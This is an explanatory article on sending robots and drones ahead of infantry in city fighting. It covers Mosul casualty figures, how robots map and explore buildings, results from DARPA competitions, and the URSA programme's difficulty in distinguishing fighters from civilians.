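# Robots in place of soldiers in city fighting: reconnaissance, the transfer of risk, and human responsibility

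## Why do armies want machines to go first in a city?

Ground robots are uncrewed land vehicles or walking machines, some of them armed. In Iraq and Afghanistan, US forces used small ones mainly to deal with bombs. Several armies now want ground robots and small drones to enter streets, buildings and tunnels ahead of the infantry, to report what is there and face the first danger. Ukraine already sends ground robots against Russian positions. Armies want these machines largely because city fighting is slow and kills both soldiers and residents in large numbers. The machines are controversial because a robot that protects a soldier may misjudge and kill a civilian, and it is unclear who would answer for the death.

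### What a city does to an attacker

In open country a modern army tries to find its enemy from far away and destroy him there. A city takes that ability away, as John Spencer, a retired US infantry officer, described in the Modern War Institute's *The Eight Rules of Urban Warfare and Why We Must Work to Change Them*. Walls shorten the view, so attackers often learn where a defender is only when he opens fire. Aircraft and satellites do not help much. Islamic State fighters in Syria and Iraq hung sheets and plastic between rooftops and moved unseen underneath. The steel inside most concrete walls blocks most forms of radar. Defenders, meanwhile, can watch the attackers come down a few streets.

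A defender can also be above, below or behind. In Grozny in 1994–95, small groups of Chechen fighters moved through tunnels between firing points and ammunition stores. Attackers cannot simply go round an occupied building, because its defenders would then shoot at their flanks and rear. The building itself may also be dangerous. In Fallujah in 2004, Spencer writes, insurgents sandbagged interiors, put booby traps on windows, doors and roofs, and prepared to fire into the courtyards and entrances they expected the Americans to use.

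Radio also works less well in cities. The US Army sent a team to study the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, and the Mosul Study Group's *What the Battle for Mosul Teaches the Force* reported that a crowded and contested radio spectrum hampered manoeuvre and that tall, dense buildings degraded drone video. This is a problem for armies that hope to send robots, which depend on the same signals. Vergun (2016), in *Advances in robotics could mean robot teammates for Soldiers*, quoted Joseph Conroy, an Army engineer who thought the uncrewed vehicles of the day relied too heavily on satellite positioning and high-bandwidth wireless links.

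Civilians may also still be in the city. In Mosul, the Iraqi government dropped leaflets telling families to stay at home, partly because it feared a mass exodus. According to CIVIC and InterAction's *Protection of Civilians in Mosul* (2017), Islamic State fighters forced civilians into areas of fighting, used them as human shields and killed those who tried to escape.

*The City Is Neutral* (2019) disputes the view that cities favour the defender. It argues that urban ground affects all sides equally even when it does not appear to, much as a British veteran of Malaya said of the jungle. The argument has some merit. Islamic State had more than two years to fortify Mosul, and much of what looks like the advantage of the terrain came from getting there first. But an attacker has to move through streets that someone else has prepared, and armies would like a machine to do this before a soldier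 does.

### Clearing one house

The U.S. Army's *Battle Drill 5 Enter Building/Clear Room* (2014), an older edition of the standard infantry drill, describes how a team of four enters a building. The squad leader chooses an entry point and positions a second team to cover the first. The four soldiers then move fast from their last cover to the wall. For those seconds they are in the open, visible from any window the covering team has missed. They may line up beside the door only for a moment. If they need an explosive charge to make an opening, they wait in cover until it has gone off.

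The second man may now throw a grenade into the room. Fragments can pass through thin walls and hit the soldiers outside, and a building weakened by earlier explosions may collapse. Any resident inside is in even greater danger. The U.S. Army therefore limits the harshest version of this tactic, a fragmentation or concussion grenade followed by bursts of automatic fire, to places where enemy fighters may be concentrated and civilians are highly unlikely to be present. The team will often have to judge this without having seen the room.

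The team then enters through the doorway, which soldiers call the "fatal funnel" because everyone in the room is looking at it and the person in it has nowhere to hide. The first man goes through and along the wall towards one corner. The team leader follows almost at once in the opposite direction, and the other two also go in opposite directions. They keep within a metre of the wall and shoot as they walk, until each reaches a position from which he controls his share of the room. The first man faces the most risk because he usually does not know the layout or who is waiting.

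Residents are in the most danger during the same few seconds. The team must tell fighters from civilians, and the drill has them check whether a person is holding a weapon. Yet its list of "immediate threats", the people whom soldiers engage first, includes anyone who is armed and ready to fire, blocks a soldier's path, is within arm's reach, or is within three to five feet of the entry point. Only the first criterion mentions a weapon, so a frightened resident standing just behind the door would count as a threat. Soldiers still have a duty to distinguish fighters from civilians, but they must do it while moving and shooting, in a room where bullets can ricochet off concrete or pass through one person towards another.

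Even when a room is empty, the team checks the walls, floor and ceiling for holes that someone might fire through. A second team then comes in to take the next room. Corridors expose soldiers at every corner. On an open staircase an enemy can see and fire through the gap between flights, so one soldier climbs and turns to cover the landing above him while another watches the highest point in view. Most staircases need a second team. Leaving for the next house is also dangerous. The U.S. Army's urban operations manual, *FM 3-06.11*, calls for speed, a low silhouette and covering fire when soldiers exit a doorway.

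Spencer notes that armies developed this drill in the 1970s for hostage rescue, where the people inside, unlike the defenders of a city, do not expect troops to enter. After heavy casualties in Fallujah, US troops stopped relying on men on foot to clear rooms and turned to tanks and indirect fire. A robot at the door may therefore replace either a soldier or a tank shell, and the difference is large for the people inside.

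### Mosul, 2016–17

The battle for Mosul shows how much time and how many troops it can take to capture a city. Iraqi forces and a US-led coalition fought to retake it from October 2016 to July 2017 (Spencer and Geroux, 2021). The battle lasted nine months instead of the three that planners had expected. The Mosul Study Group counted 94,000 attackers against 3,000 to 5,000 defenders, while Spencer and Geroux put the attackers at over 100,000 and the defenders at 3,000 to 12,000. The attackers worked one neighbourhood at a time. They put a perimeter around it, sent in special forces, armour, bulldozers and engineers to clear explosives, seal tunnels and take firing positions, and then handed it over to less experienced troops.

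Nobody knows how many Iraqi soldiers died. TRT World's *US-led coalition says over 1,200 Iraqi personnel killed in Mosul operation* (2017) gives the coalition's figure as 1,200 to 1,500 killed and about 8,000 wounded. Spencer and Geroux write of "possibly as many as 8,200" killed. The higher figure may count the wounded among the dead. Iraqi authorities could settle the matter, but they say little about their losses. The losses of the leading units are clearer. A US defence budget document, cited in The New Arab's *Iraq's elite forces suffered devastating losses in Mosul battle*, put the battle losses of the elite Counter Terrorism Service at 40 per cent.

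The fullest count of civilian deaths in Mosul comes from an Associated Press investigation, published in The Times of Israel as *9,000-plus died in battle for Mosul*. Its reporters compared a morgue list of 9,606 names with the records of independent monitors and arrived at 9,000 to 11,000 dead. Coalition or Iraqi bombardment killed about a third and Islamic State another third; the reporters could not establish who was responsible for the rest. They had confirmed only about 4,200 of the morgue's names as civilians, and some of the others were probably fighters, though the total is close to what monitors recorded during the battle. Airwars, which documents harm from air and artillery strikes, also cites a lower count by the American broadcaster NPR, based on 4,865 death certificates. The official figures are far smaller. Iraq's prime minister put civilian deaths at 1,260, and the coalition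 accepted responsibility for 326.

A household survey broadly supports the higher range, though not its exact total. Lafta, Al-Nuaimi and Burnham (2018), in *Injury and death during the ISIS occupation of Mosul and its liberation*, had physicians interview 1,202 households soon after the fighting passed. The death rate among men and boys rose from 0.71 per 1,000 person-months under Islamic State rule to 13.36 during the offensive, and among women and girls from 0.50 to 8.33. Of the 505 violent deaths that families reported across the whole period, airstrikes caused 201, other explosions 172 and gunshots 86. These numbers are probably too low, because households in which everyone had died could not be interviewed.

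Losses among soldiers and civilians are connected. Spencer and Geroux write that as Iraqi units lost men, they asked their American advisers for more fire missions to compensate. By then, the Pentagon had allowed more ground commanders to call in airstrikes. On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a building in west Mosul to kill two snipers. The Pentagon investigated and found that 105 civilians had died. It blamed explosives that Islamic State had stored in the building, but survivors told the Associated Press that there were none.

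### Who steers the machine, and what the machine does

Robots differ greatly in how much they do by themselves. In remote operation, a person steers the machine continuously over a radio link or cable. A soldier of the 25th Infantry Division drove a Kobra 710 ground robot this way at an exercise in Hawaii in 2016. Ryan (2026) points out in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* that the robots in a Ukrainian assault near Lyptsi in December 2024 still needed human operators. Under supervised autonomy, the machine acts by itself while a person watches, approves certain steps and can stop it. The Black Hornet, a pocket-sized helicopter drone that Army Times described in 2020, can fly on a satellite-guided autopilot while a soldier looks at its pictures, but the soldier can also fly it by hand.

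Full autonomy means that nobody monitors or approves the machine's steps once it has started. The engineers Vergun interviewed wanted a scout that could finish its search even after losing radio and satellite positioning, then deliver the data when the link returned. In *Full-Auto Teddy Bear*, McLain (2018) went further and imagined robots that would first locate people inside a building, later breach doors and guard staircases, and eventually clear rooms by themselves with non-lethal means.

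The machines also differ in purpose. Some only send back a picture, a heat signature or a map, and people decide what it means. Others designate targets, marking a particular person, vehicle or place for someone else's weapon. The Patriot air defence system has long used basic artificial intelligence to identify targets. Other machines fire weapons themselves. In a 2019 test in Washington State, soldiers in a Bradley fighting vehicle remotely controlled a Humvee and an older armoured carrier that provided machine-gun fire.

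A robot can rank high on one scale and low on the other. That Humvee could kill but had no autonomy, whereas a scout that finishes its search alone is fully autonomous but harmless in itself. An autonomous weapon usually means one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The line between reporting and designating is less clear than it sounds, though. If a drone labels a figure in the back room "armed" and the squad throws a grenade because of that label, the drone has in effect designated a target.

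### From tools to teammates

Remote operation takes one soldier out of danger but occupies another full time. Phil Osteen, a roboticist quoted in the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army researchers consider future autonomous robots* (2019), did not want a robot to consume a second soldier's attention completely. The Marine Corps ran into the same problem when it experimented with adding a "systems operator" to the squad to run its drone and other devices. This problem is the practical reason behind the phrase "from tools to teammates", used by the manager of the laboratory's research alliance. A teammate, in this sense, is a robot that can take a general instruction such as "check the ground floor", carry out its part of the unit's task without anyone steering each step, and come back with something useful.

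Conroy spoke of robots that act on the commander's intent "with as little guidance as possible", but warned that they must also behave as the commander expects. In 2016 he thought this would take years, if not decades. The word "teammate" describes a division of labour and does not imply loyalty or judgement. Osteen also said that the United States would always keep a human in the loop.

### The rules, and the argument for sending machines

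The law of war binds an army whether it sends soldiers or machines through the door first. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a less destructive weapon or giving a warning. Armies do not always follow their own guidance on sparing civilians. L'Osservatorio's *The challenges of urban battles* records that some Iraqi units fired artillery and improvised rockets into west Mosul although their government had told them to limit heavy weapons in crowded districts.

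The case for sending machines first is known as the risk-shifting argument. Taking a city involves tasks that regularly kill the people who do them, such as crossing the street or going first through the door. A machine can do some of these tasks, and if a bomb destroys it, the army loses equipment but nobody dies. Armies owe their soldiers protection from dangers that the mission does not require them to bear, so a machine should take the danger wherever it can. Osteen called soldiering "the most dangerous profession on Earth" and thought it a responsibility to make the job a little safer. The Ukrainian version, which Ryan quotes from an October 2026 article by David Kirichenko and Xen, is that infantry wins wars and needs protecting, "which is why the robots go to the enemy first".

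## How does a machine explore a street, a building or a tunnel?

Suppose a squad sends a four-legged robot through the front door of a house that nobody has scouted. The robot has no floor plan, satellite positioning is unreliable indoors, and the radio may fail after a few walls. The robot has to measure its surroundings, keep track of its own position, choose a direction, get up and down stairs and bring its findings back. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, tested machines on these tasks in two programmes: Fast Lightweight Autonomy, which involved flying small drones between 2015 and 2018, and the Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021 with a contest in a Kentucky cavern. Robots have improved a good deal since then, at least at getting around.

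### Sensing

The main sensor is often a lidar, which fires laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection gives one distance, and many thousands of them give a three-dimensional outline of the room, even in the dark. A lidar cannot capture the text on a sign, so most robots also carry cameras. A thermal camera detects a warm body in an unlit room, but not one behind a wall. Microphones can pick up voices around a corner, but they give only a rough direction, and a drone's rotors tend to drown out the voices.

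CERBERUS, the university-led team that won the Subterranean Challenge, combined lidar with ordinary and thermal cameras because these sensors fail in different conditions. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022), in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, report that the robots' lamps reached about seven metres, which was enough in a tunnel but left the far walls of the large cave dark. Motion-triggered machines filled some passages with smoke, which produced false features in the camera images and could corrupt the laser measurements. The robots still got through because their software could rely on whichever sensor was working.

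### Drawing a map and finding a position on it

A robot needs a map to work out where it is, and it needs its position to draw the map, so simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) does both together. The software first estimates the robot's new position from its movements. It then compares the latest scan with the map so far, corrects the position to make the two fit, and adds anything new to the map.

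Suppose a robot's leg and motion sensors estimate that it is 10.0 metres down a corridor, with a typical error of 0.5 metres because its feet slip. Its lidar measures 2.4 metres to a door frame already mapped at 12.0 metres, which puts the robot at 9.6 metres, with a typical error of 0.1 metres. The software weights each estimate by one over the square of its typical error, so the first gets a weight of 1/0.25 = 4 and the second 1/0.01 = 100. The combined position is (4 × 10.0 + 100 × 9.6) / 104, or about 9.62 metres. If the lidar then detects a second door frame 3 metres ahead, the software adds it to the map at 12.62 metres.

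Any error in the robot's estimate of its position passes into the map, and from there into later estimates. Engineers call this gradual error "drift". It shrinks when the robot returns to a place already on the map, because the software can then adjust the whole route so that its two ends meet.

After the Subterranean final, Tranzatto and colleagues compared their four walking robots' estimated positions with DARPA's survey of the course. The average error ranged from 0.22 metres for the best robot to 1.81 metres for the worst. An error of 1.8 metres could place a person on the wrong side of a wall on the map. Pooling the data from all four robots cut the average to between 0.20 and 0.36 metres, but only in processing after the event. During the run, the pooled map failed in a long white corridor, where the smooth walls had no features for the cameras to track and lidar scans from different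 points were too similar to tell apart reliably.

The map usually consists of small cells, each with a probability that something solid fills it. Suppose a cell starts at 50 per cent and one laser return raises this to 70, which is odds of 7 to 3. A second return multiplies the odds by 7/3 again and gives 84 per cent, and a third gives 93. This arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent. Smoke can make them dependent, since a lingering cloud may reflect the laser repeatedly until the map shows a wall that is not there.

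### Choosing where to look next

Roboticists call the boundary between known free space and unknown space a frontier. In frontier-based exploration, which Yamauchi proposed in 1997, the robot goes to a frontier, scans, updates the map and repeats until no frontier is left. *Autonomous Frontier-Based Exploration with VLM Guidance* (Aitha and Zakhor, 2026) defines a frontier cell as a free cell next to at least one unknown cell. In the sketch below, each square is one metre wide. X is a wall, a dot is free floor, a question mark is unknown, and R is the robot, which entered from the bottom.

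```
X ? X X X X ? X
X . . . R . . X
X X X X . X X X
```

The two ends of the corridor are frontiers, because each lies beside an opening the robot has not scanned. The right end is 2 metres away and the left end is 3 metres away. A robot that always takes the nearest frontier goes right, finds, say, a cupboard, and walks 5 metres back to the left opening. The squad learns about the room on the left after the robot has walked 7 metres instead of 3.

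Next-best-view planning is meant to avoid this by estimating how much unknown space the robot would see from each position. For example, the software might estimate that there is 1 square metre behind the right-hand opening, which is 2 metres away, and 12 square metres behind the left-hand one, which is 3 metres away. Dividing area by distance gives scores of 0.5 and 4, so the robot goes left. But a cupboard and a room may look the same on the map until the robot gets there, so the estimate has to be based on something other than the map.

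A vision-language model, which works with images and text together, can choose where a robot explores next. Aitha and Zakhor's software sends Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the map and a photograph of each frontier, where mapped space meets unmapped space, and the model picks one. In six simulated interiors the robot covered over 90 per cent of the floor every time, more than any of four older planners. In one of them it covered almost everything in 469 metres of travel, while a simple frontier planner travelled 517 metres and covered 90 per cent. The scoring credited every planner with all the floor within five metres of the robot, which probably inflates the totals more than it distorts the comparison. The model's need for an internet connection is a bigger obstacle for soldiers, because a robot in a cellar may not have one.

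Exploration of this kind ends when no frontiers remain, even if the robot has not searched the whole building. A closed door looks like a wall on the map, so the software may mark a floor as complete when the robot has not entered a locked room. The robots in the Subterranean Challenge had little or no ability to move obstacles. Aitha and Zakhor's software also discards small frontiers because the robot could not fit through them. That is sensible in an office, but soldiers clearing a room look for such gaps because someone may be able to fire through them.

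### Stairs

A simple map stores one height for each point on the ground, so it cannot show one floor above another. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *TravExplorer* that a map recording only solid and empty space marks stairs as solid, so the software may treat them as an obstacle instead of a way up.

A robot dog's lidar also sits low, so from the bottom of a flight of stairs its beams graze the steps and return only scattered points, according to Yuan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RAEM*. The planner then sets targets irregularly across the stairs, and the robot may fall as it turns sharply from one to the next. Yuan and colleagues' software moves each target to the centre of the step. Where the map has gaps, it looks for a path over nearby steps the lidar has already measured. Their robot explored a five-floor stairwell with one lidar and an onboard computer.

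Going down stairs is also difficult. In a practice run before the Subterranean Challenge final, a CERBERUS robot could not plan a way down a long flight because its lidar never detected the bottom, and the human supervisor had to order it down. Terrain like this helped legged robots displace wheeled ones. Only two of eleven teams relied mainly on legged robots in the first year of the challenge, but all of the top six teams in the final used four-legged robots.

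### Keeping in touch

How far a drone's signal carries indoors depends heavily on the building. For the US Army, Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report*, ran over 230 tests on eight small drones, most of them existing commercial or military models. In one test, they kept the operator in place and moved the drone behind more and more walls. In a university building, the seven drones they flew stayed in contact through two to five walls, at 20 to 31 metres. Concrete floors blocked the signal more. One drone lost contact at the first floor and four more at the second, while the Black Hornet stayed in contact through four floors.

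The video was also delayed, usually by 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, but by 2.5 seconds for the Black Hornet through three floors and by about 8 seconds for the Skydio X2D through five walls. A pilot can't steer a drone through a doorway with an 8-second delay. When the testers jammed the radio, a Vantage Vesper received few of its pilot's commands, kept climbing, veered into a wall and broke apart.

Battery life also limits the drones. Those that completed the indoor flying test lasted between 8 and 32 minutes. Drones used far less power when they landed and watched from one spot, and the Parrot ANAFI did this for over five hours. Taking off can also be a problem. The Skydio crashed when it tried to launch in a corridor with a 2.4-metre ceiling.

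A robot can extend its communication link by leaving relays behind. CERBERUS's robots carried eight small radio relays into the final and parked a cabled vehicle at the main junction as a hub. They dropped only three of the relays, partly because the supervisor was too busy to decide where the others should go. Vehicles can also act as relays. *New autonomous robot extends communication beyond line-of-sight* (White, 2015) describes an Army demonstration in which two self-driving robots passed video back to a command vehicle that was out of sight.

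Alternatively, the robot can leave radio range and come back to report. CERBERUS gave its robots between 5 and 13 minutes to explore and about as long to return, so some findings could be 20 minutes old when they arrived. That delay matters a great deal if the robot has found a person, who may have moved, but hardly at all if it has found a backpack on the floor.

Losing contact also makes ordinary mishaps worse. Two CERBERUS robots found that obstacles had closed behind them. One was still in radio range, and the supervisor sent it elsewhere. The other was out of range and spent the rest of the run trying to retrace a blocked route, while the supervisor did not know it was still working. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) concludes that because of jamming and poor underground radio, legged robots need to work without a human in the loop. This may be acceptable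 for a scout, but for an armed robot it is harder to reconcile with Osteen's assurance that the United States would always keep a human in the loop.

### What the soldiers receive

A squad leader under fire needs a map with recognisable objects marked on it more than a cloud of laser points. In the second phase of Fast Lightweight Autonomy, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Draper Laboratory had a drone recognise cars in a mock town and mark them on the digital map that US forces already carry on handheld devices. DARPA's *Faster, Lighter, Smarter* (2018) explains that a soldier could tap a mark to see a photograph of the car. Soldiers could also switch off the drone's radio to avoid giving away their position, then download the map afterwards.

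Army researchers tested a ground robot in New York City in August 2019. A soldier directed it with hand gestures and by looking where it should go. The robot mapped its surroundings without satellite positioning and located an object of interest. Augmented-reality glasses, which lay graphics over the wearer's view, showed the soldier the map, the robot's plan and the object. The U.S. Army's *Researchers join forces; experiment with latest technologies to support future military operations* (2019) gives no success rate.

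The same laboratory then built a robot that patrols an area, compares each laser scan with earlier ones and displays any changes on the soldier's glasses. A new heap of rubble, for instance, might hide a bomb. The U.S. Army's *Army robo-teammate can detect, share 3-D changes in real-time* (2020) reports that people could interpret the changes even when the robot used a cheaper, coarser lidar. The researchers left false alarms to future work. This is a serious gap in battle, where shelling and residents alter a street all the time. The robot also cannot detect a change in a house it has never entered.

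It is also unclear how much such displays help. A soldier needs to keep track of the robot and notice the surroundings, but *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly measured how well people tracked the robot, with little attention to whether they noticed more of their surroundings.

### The drone flights, 2016–18

Fast Lightweight Autonomy asked whether a small drone could reach a distant point and return with no pilot, satellite positioning or radio link. Three teams fitted the same model of quadcopter with their own sensors and software. Each drone received a distance and compass bearing, a satellite photograph and a picture of the object at its goal. Norton and Yanco (2025), in *Threading the Needle*, give the results of the first phase:

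| Test | Attempts | Reached the goal | Also returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, April 2016 | 120 | 59% | not required |
| Woods and open ground, November 2016 | 136 | 29% | 14% |
| Woods and structures, January 2017 | 253 | 36% | 15% |
| Outdoors, indoors and back, May 2017 | 303 | 16% | 8% |

*Fast, Autonomous Flight in GPS-Denied and Cluttered Environments* (2017) describes the warehouse as a mock-up about 65 metres long with aisles 3 metres wide. Each test added new difficulties, so the falling success rates do not mean that the software got worse. The last test is closest to what a squad would want. In its hardest task, the drone had to fly through dense scrub, across tarmac, through a large door into a dim and cluttered interior, and back again. The sudden change of light was a problem for the cameras. The standard of success was also loose. A drone counted as having arrived if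 it came within about 12 metres of the target, so in a terraced street it could succeed by reaching the house next door.

In the second phase, a University of Pennsylvania drone flew through an upstairs window with inches to spare, looked for open rooms along a hallway, descended a stairwell and left by an open door. This was close to the scouting that infantry want. But DARPA's account does not give the number of attempts, and Norton and Yanco left the phase out because its tests did not allow a side-by-side comparison.

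### The cavern, 2021

The Subterranean Challenge tested searching as well as movement. Eight teams took turns sending robots into a course that combined a mine, a subway station and a cave. Organisers had placed 40 objects inside, including mannequins, backpacks, mobile phones and a gas-filled room. Each team had an hour, and only one person could communicate with the robots. A team scored a point for identifying an object correctly and reporting its location to within five metres. Each team could submit only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing.

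CERBERUS and the Australian team CSIRO Data61 both scored 23, and the other teams scored 18, 17, 13, 7, 2 and 2 (DARPA, 2021). CERBERUS won the tie because it scored its last point earlier. Even the top two teams each missed 17 of the 40 objects. CERBERUS used all 45 of its reports, and 22 of them scored no points.

Covering more ground did not guarantee a higher score. Team Explorer, from Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State universities, mapped nearly the whole course, more than any other team, but came fourth with 17 points (Aupperlee, *Team Explorer Places Fourth in DARPA SubT Challenge*, 2021). Team MARBLE explored only about half the course and scored 18 (*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, 2023).

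The robots' reliability also varied. One of Explorer's robots reached the edge of a cliff while searching and fell about 20 feet. CERBERUS's four walking robots never fell, but they were operational for only 31 to 69 per cent of their time on the course. The team's small drone flew up into the staging area instead of the cave, and its safety pilot had to land it.

### Indoors and underground in 2026

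Robots now get around much more reliably. In *Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines* (2026), a robot dog walked through narrow, sloping and pitch-black passages and reached its goal in all 20 trials, covering a total of 717 metres in about 29 minutes. It walked to set goals, which is easier than exploring. In *OmniPlanner* (2026), a ground robot exploring an abandoned mine covered 358 metres in 19.5 minutes. *The Unified Autonomy Stack* (2026) reports that a legged robot explored the entire ground floor of a university building, including its narrow corridors. A squad waiting behind a wall may prefer a slow robot to none, but the two mine robots averaged only 0.3 to 0.4 metres a second, well below a person's walking pace.

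Finding a particular object is harder than walking to a set goal, because the robot must also recognise the object. Zheng and colleagues gave a robot dog requests such as "find the fire extinguisher" in unfamiliar buildings, sometimes with the object on another floor. Their software scores each camera image by how well it matches the request, and the robot uses the scores to choose which frontier to explore. This is quicker than having a large model make every decision. The researchers ran 50 real-world trials with no prior map and no human help.

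Even a robot that usually finds what it is looking for would leave soldiers with some doubt. Suppose a house has a 50 per cent chance of containing a bomb, and a robot finds 80 per cent of such bombs. If the robot finds nothing, there is still about a 17 per cent chance that the house contains one. In a defended city the robot would probably miss more, because defenders can hide the bomb, bar the doors or jam the robot's radio.

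## Can a machine tell a fighter from a civilian?

A robot that has searched a house may report a warm body in the back room. The squad outside has to decide whether that person is a fighter, which a thermal image does not show. DARPA worked on this problem in a programme called Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), which began in 2019. Its drones would approach people in the street, warn them and record how they responded. DARPA appears never to have published how often this method was right. It would probably produce many false alarms, because fighters are usually a small minority of the people in a city.

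### Finding a person and judging one

Software can detect people by their familiar shape and body heat. Its makers can test it by having someone mark every person in a few thousand photographs, then counting how many the software misses. Weapons are harder to detect because they are small and a crutch or a length of pipe can look like a rifle, but in most cases a clear enough photograph will still show whether an object is a weapon.

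A photograph is often not enough to establish whether someone is a lawful target. The duty to attack only fighters has exceptions. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers may not attack fighters who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action. A shopkeeper with a rifle may only be guarding his shop. An unarmed man with a phone may be directing mortar fire or waiting for his brother, and a better camera would not show which. Positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that a person or object is a lawful target, therefore often depends on what the person is trying to do.

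In October 2020 DARPA invited proposals for a smaller programme, Non-Escalatory Engagement to reduce Dimensionality (NEED). According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks NEED proposals*, the agency thought software could not accurately identify threats by passive observation, because threats are rare and enemies hide their preparations in the routines of city life. It still considered human judgement the most reliable method, despite people's biases and faulty memories.

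Route Fifty (2020) explains the idea with a person loitering near a military installation, who may be waiting for a bus or studying a target. A guard could question him, but that might anger the neighbourhood. An uncrewed vehicle could instead block his view. If he moves to regain his view, he may be watching the installation, and if he stays seated, he is probably waiting for the bus. The test gives some evidence, though a man who gets up may only want to see whether the bus is coming.

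Image recognition has improved greatly since then, and current models can describe a street scene in detail. This should reduce errors about what is visible, such as whether an object is a crutch, but it helps much less with cases like the two men on the corner, where the picture doesn't contain the answer.

### URSA's warnings and tests

US forces find hidden enemies in a city largely by patrolling on foot, which puts the patrol at risk. DARPA's *URSA* describes an alternative in which soldiers would supervise autonomous systems that detect hostile forces and positively identify them before any US troops meet them. A person would still decide whether to escalate. DARPA planned two phases over 36 months, with up to $22 million for the first, according to Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior*. Williams (2019), in *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?*, puts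 the program's contracts with Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems, SRI International and Soar Technology at a combined $22.6 million.

Philip Root, the Army lieutenant colonel who managed URSA, took the method from military checkpoints. In Defense One's *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?*, he described a van approaching at 55 miles an hour. The soldiers have 15 seconds to work out whether it is full of explosives or children, and the two vans look the same from outside. So they put out a stop sign, and if the driver ignores it, they may send up a flare or fire warning shots. Each response to these signals, which Root called probes, gives the soldiers a little more information.

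URSA would use probes on people anywhere in a city. A drone might announce that US forces were approaching and recommend that people go into the nearest building. Someone who did not react might be deaf, or the street might be noisy, so the drone could try shining a laser on the ground. It might also play a popping sound, since fighters and civilians might respond differently.

DARPA's own example, which Route Fifty reproduces, shows how the evidence would build up. A fixed sensor detects someone crossing an intersection towards a US installation, away from the normal footpaths. A drone warns the person by loudspeaker, and the person runs into a building. When someone comes out of a door at the other end, the software confirms that it is the same person and sends another drone, which finds him heading for the restricted area again. This drone sets off a non-lethal flash-bang at a safe distance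 to get his attention, then gives a sterner warning. A third drone flies in front of him and shines an eye-safe laser dot on him, but his gait and direction do not change. URSA then alerts the human supervisor, with a summary of the warnings, his responses and his location.

Most soldiers would reasonably find this man suspicious. But a civilian might have done much of what he did. He ran indoors after the warning, which is what Root's sample message would have told him to do. A father whose child was on the other side of the installation might keep walking whatever the drones did. The supervisor also becomes involved very late in the example, after a drone has set off a flash-bang near someone who may be harmless. That is hard to reconcile with Root's assurance that the autonomy would at no point do this on its own.

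Root was also inconsistent about what a failed probe would prove. He said that once civilians had had every opportunity to leave, anyone left would have hostile intent. A moment later he said that a person who stayed outside might have a very good reason and need not be hostile. The later statement is right. In Mosul, for example, many residents could not safely leave.

### The ethics panel and the manager's doubts

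A panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and other academics met every quarter and gave URSA written guidance. Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* reports that the panel started before DARPA had any contractors at work. Root said that programmes might previously have considered legal and ethical questions only at the end.

One adviser, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was less comfortable with automation that makes judgements than with automation that presents facts to people. He said machines were not very good at determining whether a person is a combatant.

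Scharre's distinction is useful but hard to apply to a summary like URSA's. If the supervisor reads that a man "ignored three warnings", the summary already includes a software judgement that he noticed and understood them. The facts are that three drones made noises or shone lights and the man kept walking.

Root was not convinced that URSA would work, though he thought someone should try it. Social scientists had little data on how people respond to drones that approach them. He pointed out that suspects who get angry under interrogation are often innocent, and that a person having a bad day might throw a rock at the drone. The programme might terrorise the population and make matters worse, so he wanted probes to start only where there was some suspicion. But in DARPA's example, suspicion began when someone left the normal footpaths, which everyone does when a street is full of rubble.

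NEED was partly an answer to this worry. DARPA asked each applicant to describe ten actions that a drone or ground vehicle could take without raising tension, the responses the applicant expected, and how the vehicle would detect them. The threats included ambushes, smuggling and the planting of explosives. It was a modest attempt at a difficult problem, with each award capped at $1 million.

### How URSA ended

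The first phase was to last 18 months and end with a demonstration by each contractor, after which DARPA expected to keep about two, according to FCW (2019). Kitware, a software company on the team led by Soar Technology, says its team was the only one of three to reach the second phase. Williams had listed four contractors, and it is unclear what happened to the fourth.

Kitware's job was to detect people on video, recognise the same person from different cameras and identify what that person was doing. The cameras were fixed or mounted on drones and ground robots. The company planned to run field tests until spring 2022. DARPA's podcast page *Integrating ELSI* (2024) described URSA in the past tense as an example of how to build ethical advice into a programme. The page gave no results, and DARPA does not appear to have released a final report or any error rates.

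The public knows more about URSA's ethics panel than about its accuracy. This is a loss, because DARPA had built a testbed to produce accuracy figures. The agency intended to measure sensitivity, the share of threats that the system recognised, and specificity, the share of harmless people that it correctly left alone, and to compare both with a person working unaided. Other armies could have learned something even from a poor result.

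DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), a later programme, will not fill the gap. It sought ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act in it. The programme, which also has an outside ethics group, has the stated aim of studying how such systems reason about difficult situations. It does not cover how well they detect and classify objects, though a weapon that reasons perfectly about sparing civilians could still kill one it had misclassified as a fighter.

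### What Squad X showed its operator

Squad X, another DARPA programme that Root managed, paired small infantry units with drones and ground robots. In *Knock, knock. Who’s there?*, Stone describes a week of tests with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California. The developers had trained the ground system to concentrate on doors and windows so that it could find people as soon as they appeared. Infrared sensors helped it detect people in shadow.

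When the Marine operator clicked on a map, the display showed the movement the robot had detected, a still image, any weapon it had found and its classification of the person as a threat. This is better than an alarm alone, because the operator can look at the picture and disagree. But the display can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The movement shows only that somebody is there, who could be a civilian. If the software has mistaken a pipe for a rifle, nothing else on the screen supports classifying the person as a threat.

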